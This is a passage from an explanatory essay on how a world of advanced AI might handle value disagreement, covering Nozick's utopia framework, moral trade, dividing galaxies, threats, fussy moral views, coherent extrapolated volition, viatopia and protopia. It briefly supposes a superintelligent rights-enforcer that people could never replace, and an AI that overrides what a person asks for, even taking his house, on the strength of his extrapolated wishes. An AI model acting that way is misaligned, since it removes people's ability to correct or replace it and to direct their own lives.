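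The argument works best for wishes about one's own life. Abundance can give a man a garden and his neighbour a workshop, but it can't make them both mayor, because the office is a positional good. It also can't satisfy someone who thinks nobody anywhere should use a bliss device if others want to use one. How well the argument works therefore depends on how much people care about what others do.

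### A framework of many communities

Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asked readers to imagine any world they like and fill it with people. Everyone there can stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, and the people in that world can do the same. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world they would rather live in.

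An absolute monarch couldn't keep subjects in such a world, because they would leave for an identical one without the monarch. Communities couldn't underpay a useful member for long either. If a doctor is worth 100 to each of several communities and one offers her 60, another gains by offering 70, and the bidding continues until she receives nearly 100. Nozick expected stable worlds to contain people with many different talents who enjoy each other's company.

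For the real world, Nozick proposed a minimal state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise lets them form any communities they like. A community could ban alcohol or abolish private property, as long as its members joined voluntarily and could leave. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains his reasoning that, even if one ideal pattern for society existed, people and their relationships are so complex that nobody would be likely to design it correctly in advance.

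Advanced AI could make this more practical, since small groups could afford to found their own towns if robots built houses cheaply. But Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) notes that real communities are hard to join and leave, and that they affect their neighbours. A town that breeds new viruses endangers every other town, even if all its residents love living there.

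### Children and the right to leave

In his thought experiment, Nozick didn't let the creator of a world design inhabitants who most want to live in it. Otherwise someone could imagine a world of slaves whose greatest wish was to be slaves, and nobody would leave. He also ruled out giving people a past that the creator knows will make them most want to live there. But parents do something similar when they raise a child to love their way of life.

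Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* warns that parents in isolated communities might mistreat their children. A girl who has learned only housework and has never met an outsider may have the right to leave at 18 but not know where to go. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Most Amish children later join the church, either because they like the life or because they aren't prepared for any other.

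The state could require every community to teach children about other ways of life. That would help the girl, but communities that exist largely to keep children away from outside influences would lose the freedom the framework was meant to give them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that a society should force people to respect only negative rights (rights against harm and interference). Such rights would protect a child from beatings but wouldn't entitle her to schooling.

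Adults can find it hard to leave too. Someone who leaves a strict religious community may lose their home, job and family. A guaranteed income and cheap housing would make up for much of the material loss, but the person's parents might still refuse to speak to them.

Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes an argument by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas that a minimal state is badly suited to protecting the right to leave a community. The state would have to collect taxes, which might ruin communities that produce little surplus. A highly automated economy would weaken this objection, because a tiny share of its output could pay for the protection.

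A more serious problem is that if a superintelligent system enforced everyone's rights, people might never be able to replace it as their ruler, even if they could choose which town to live in. Teslo complains that even optimistic visions of life after advanced AI leave little room for people to determine their own future.

### People who care what happens elsewhere

Nozick thought it would be wrong to ban something merely because knowing about it makes other people unhappy. His example was a racially mixed couple holding hands. This is a good reply to people who are disgusted by what their neighbours do, but a weak one to people who object for the sake of a victim. A vegetarian who wants to close a slaughterhouse in the next town thinks the animals have a claim not to be killed, and isn't asking anyone to protect her feelings.

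The framework therefore can't leave every moral question to the communities. Someone has to decide who has rights, and Nozick deliberately left open which properties give a being the full rights that humans have. If digital minds have such rights, a town that deletes them is committing murder and the state has to stop it; otherwise, the town is only deleting software. Letting each town decide would leave digital minds unprotected in any town that denied them these rights.

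People may also care about what the future as a whole is like. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for successors with radically different values. Separate communities could satisfy both groups only if each accepted the other's future existing alongside its own.

### Moral trade

People who dislike each other's behaviour can sometimes bargain over it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the title phrase to mean trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, while Paul eats meat and gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian.

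Suppose Victoria earns $50,000 a year and gives $100 to charities that fight poverty. Under the deal, she gives $500 and Paul stops eating meat. Paul eats meat mainly because it is convenient, and he thinks an extra $400 for the poor is well worth giving it up. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's moral views.

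People with directly opposed aims can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the gifts would cancel out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each will expect the two gifts together to do as much for their cause as giving $500 to their own campaign alone. They should still agree to the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

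A few such trades have happened. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped people who favoured Ralph Nader in closely contested states swap votes with people who favoured Al Gore in safe ones. Nader's total stayed the same, while Gore gained votes where they could affect the result. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge offered to take matching donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions.

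Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. The second is much harder to check, because even Paul may not know. People may also start doing harm in order to sell a promise to stop. A man who thinks animals don't matter might take up eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to give it up.

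In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts and find deals that people would never think of. If Paul made a deal about what he eats, superintelligence would make it easy to monitor his diet, but working out what he would have eaten without the deal would still require a very good model of him.

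### Dividing the galaxies

Trade could achieve much more when groups want very different amounts of the universe. Suppose two equally powerful groups are dividing all the resources humanity can reach. The Homebodies want a happy, free society near Earth, in a region with a millionth of those resources, and they care very little about anywhere else. The Expanders want as many happy lives as possible and don't mind where.

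| Arrangement | How much of what they want the Homebodies get | How much the Expanders get |
|---|---|---|
| The groups split every region equally | About 50% | 50% |
| The Homebodies take the region near Earth and the Expanders take the rest | Nearly 100% | 99.9999% |

Both groups get about twice as much of what they want, and neither has to persuade the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example, in which one group builds its utopia in the Milky Way and another gets every other galaxy within reach.

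The Homebodies gain this much only because an equal split would have divided the region near Earth. If they already owned all of it, along with half of everything else, they would have almost everything they wanted before any trade. They would lose very little by giving up the distant galaxies, but they would have little reason to do so unless the Expanders offered something else, such as a promise to prevent suffering in the galaxies they settle.

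Two groups of Expanders would find it harder to help each other, because each would want every galaxy for itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with similar values can have less to gain from trade than people with very different ones. Two believers who each want the universe to worship a different god have no obvious compromise, though either could make a deal with an environmentalist. Some goods can serve two views. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom might agree to fill a galaxy with beings who are both blissful and wise.

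### Bans and threats

Suppose the Homebodies also think it is wrong to create digital minds anywhere, and care about this as much as they care about their own society. The Expanders want to create digital minds because a biological life uses a thousand times as many resources as a digital one. Creating them would leave the Homebodies with only half of what they want, while banning them in every galaxy would leave the Expanders with only 0.1% of what they want.

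The Expanders would give up almost anything to avoid the ban, but they have nothing to offer the Homebodies, who already have everything else they want. When people want little, it is easier to divide the galaxies but harder to find something they would accept in exchange for a concession.

If the question went to a vote, a majority could impose the ban without paying for it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might see as outlawing the best experiences people can buy. Governments can defend those bans by citing the drugs' risks, but they would need a different argument to ban a perfectly safe bliss device. Concentrated power is another danger, because people with unusual values can't trade if a few others already own everything.

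Threats are worse than bans because they give people a reason to create what others hate most. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob then either gives up resources for something he doesn't value or lets the animals suffer, and either way he would prefer that Alice had never made the threat.

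Even rare threats could do enormous harm if people carried them out. If 1% of resources went to carrying out threats and the rest produced happiness, someone who weighs suffering 200 times as heavily as happiness would think the result much worse than an empty universe.

Contracts that nobody can break might make this problem worse, because Alice could use one to bind herself to carry out her threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They also say they haven't studied threats in depth. Little research on the subject is public, partly because researchers worry that discussing threats could make them more likely.

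### Easygoing and fussy views

How much trade would need to achieve depends partly on how hard it is to make a future nearly as good as it could be. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many futures come close to the best one humanity could achieve, and fussy if only very few do. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best achievable one.

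One test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or in space and are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, animals suffer very little, and nature has recovered. An easygoing liberal, who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose, would consider this future at least mostly great.

Someone with a fussy view could think that this future wastes nearly all of its potential, even though few of its happy citizens would notice anything wrong. On a view that counts every additional happy life equally, filling the whole Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A hedonist might regret that people spend their time on friendship and art when pure bliss would feel better. Someone who believes that digital minds have rights might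 object that the citizens own billions of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. If there are ten factors and a future scores 80% of the maximum on each, its value is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or about 11% of the maximum. To be mostly great, it would have to score more than 93% on every factor. If value were the average of the factors instead, the same future would score 80%.

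They support multiplication with an analogy to ordinary lives. Someone with good friends, work they love and plenty of money can still have a poor life if they are severely depressed, because the depression spoils the rest. This is plausible for happiness, which affects how much people get out of other goods, but less convincing for diversity. If everyone in a happy, free society had similar tastes, the society as a whole would be duller, but it is hard to see why each person would lose most of what made life good.

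The model's result also depends on whether the factors are independent. Suppose each of ten issues has an 80% chance of going completely right, and any single failure ruins the future. If the issues are independent, the chance that all ten go right is only 11%. If one common cause, such as whether people debate honestly, decides all ten, the chance is 80%. The number of factors matters too, and nobody has a principled way of counting them. The model is also too optimistic in one respect, because no factor can fall below zero. It therefore leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which settlers spread suffering animals across the galaxies.

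A view that puts a limit on a future's value can still make a mostly great future hard to reach. Suppose each extra good thing adds less than the one before, so that one star system of happy people already provides slightly more than half of the greatest possible value. If bad things work the same way, one star system of misery takes away slightly more than half. A civilisation could then fill 10^22 star systems with happiness, allow misery in just one, and still not reach a mostly great future.

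A view can avoid this result by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such a view is probably easygoing, but they object to what it implies about a universe in which vast misery exactly balances vast happiness. That universe would be worth nothing, yet adding a single happy star system would make it mostly great.

Fussy views also have a disturbing implication. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value, someone who thinks common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best future should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would consider that a good reason to reject the fussy view. It seems stranger to risk killing everyone in a wonderful society than to misjudge an imaginary universe in which misery and happiness balance. But Moorhouse and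 MacAskill make a strong case that a future can contain a serious wrong that few people in it notice, as slave-owning societies did.

### Whether people would come to agree

A narrow target matters less if most people end up aiming at it. People already agree on much, including the value of health, wealth and freedom, and AI could correct many of their factual mistakes. But in *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that agreement would go far enough. People value health and wealth largely because both are useful for many purposes. Once everyone has plenty of both, hedonists and people who value achievement will want to use them differently.

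One paper compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together. If they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after centuries of it.

People with different values could still reach the same conclusions if something guided their reasoning. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinions, and such facts might guide people who reason well. But people might not like the conclusions they reached. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that, after endless reflection, he would conclude that he should give the money to strangers, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

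If there are no such facts, there is even less reason to expect agreement. People would start with different intuitions and different ideas of how to reflect. Some would give up an intuition to make their theory simpler, while others would keep the intuition. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are the happiest.

Wealth might make people more generous, since someone who has bought everything they want may as well use the rest to help others. Moorhouse and MacAskill find little sign of this among billionaires, whose combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away only around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about a far richer world, because many billionaires still want to expand their companies or leave money to their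 children.

The authors therefore put more hope in some people finding the right values and trading with everyone else. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve on average less than 1% of its potential. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10%. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it matters much less to someone with an easygoing view, who would be satisfied with common-sense utopia.

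### Acting on what people would want

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way for a superintelligent AI to serve people who disagree. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. An AI that served Fred's real aim would give him box B.

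Yudkowsky hoped this would give people less reason to fight over whose values to put into the AI. It would also leave room for moral progress, whereas an AI that permanently enforced the values of 1800 would have kept slavery. As a precaution, he wanted stopping the AI from doing something to require less agreement than making it act.

The main objection is that people's improved wishes may not agree, which might leave the AI with very little to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts about reflection apply here, because someone has to choose how the AI extrapolates those wishes, and different methods could produce different answers. The AI could still prevent disasters that nearly everyone opposes, but that would not settle the dispute between the Homebodies and the Expanders.

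People might also reject what their improved selves would choose. Fred is glad to get box B because he can open it and see the diamond. He would probably be less pleased if the AI took away his house because a much wiser Fred would have given it to charity. Explaining the reasons might not persuade him. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to imagine persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy is important.

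### Keeping options open, or improving things gradually

MacAskill proposes postponing the choice of a final goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can still get a good education. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars.

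Viatopia would also have institutions that encourage people to reflect, help better arguments win and keep many futures possible. MacAskill stresses that this list is provisional. He rejects aiming directly at a utopia because people in every generation have been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found the results appalling.

Keeping options open favors some people over others. Someone who believes that creating digital minds is always wrong wants to close that option for good, and an 80-year-old may die before everyone else has finished reflecting. The proposal is also in tension with itself, because MacAskill wants viatopian institutions to be hard to overthrow, and a society that adopted them would already have ruled out some futures.

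Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, thinks people should stop aiming for a perfect end state. *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026) describes a world that gets perhaps 1 or 2% better every year. Anything that improves by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, or in about 35 at 2%. Kelly expects each solution to create new problems, as ships created shipwrecks and cheap food created obesity. Progress is the benefit that remains after those problems, above all a wider range of choices. Three hundred years ago most people could only be farmers, while their descendants can become chefs, mathematicians or web designers.

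Kelly objects that a utopia would be boring and that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison". Small improvements avoid much of this conflict, because people can agree to cure a disease without agreeing on what society should finally become. They can also see what went wrong with a small change and correct it.

MacAskill replies that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some idea of where they were headed in order to choose which to tackle first. If they only solved urgent problems one by one, they would have no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. Kelly's approach also assumes that mistakes can be undone. That assumption is reasonable for schools and hospitals, but the first groups to settle space might claim nearly all the resources that humanity will ever reach.

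Cave wants to keep the ambition that Kelly gives up. He argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. His "pragmatic utopianism" combines hope with humility. He wants AI to help establish the conditions in which people can flourish, a goal they can work towards without a finished plan.

People disagree about what flourishing is, so a hedonist and an objective list theorist could both be humble and hopeful and still want to bring up children differently. Humility makes compromise easier, since each admits that the other might be right. It helps less when they have to choose between two policies now and can't try both.

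The four proposals would deal with the dispute over digital minds in different ways.

| Proposal | What might happen to the Expanders' plan |
|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI would help only if the two groups' informed wishes agreed |
| Viatopia | The groups would postpone any irreversible decision while they debated what digital minds are owed |
| Protopia | People might create a few digital minds, see what problems arose and try to fix them |
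| Pragmatic utopianism | People would decide together what kind of society they wanted, then revise the plan as they learned more |

A society could combine these approaches. It could improve medicine and schools step by step, but delay claims on distant galaxies until people had thought much harder about what to do with them. Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that such a delay would waste very little of the galaxies' potential. But a group that didn't want to wait could leave first, so the others would need a way to stop it or a deal it preferred to leaving.
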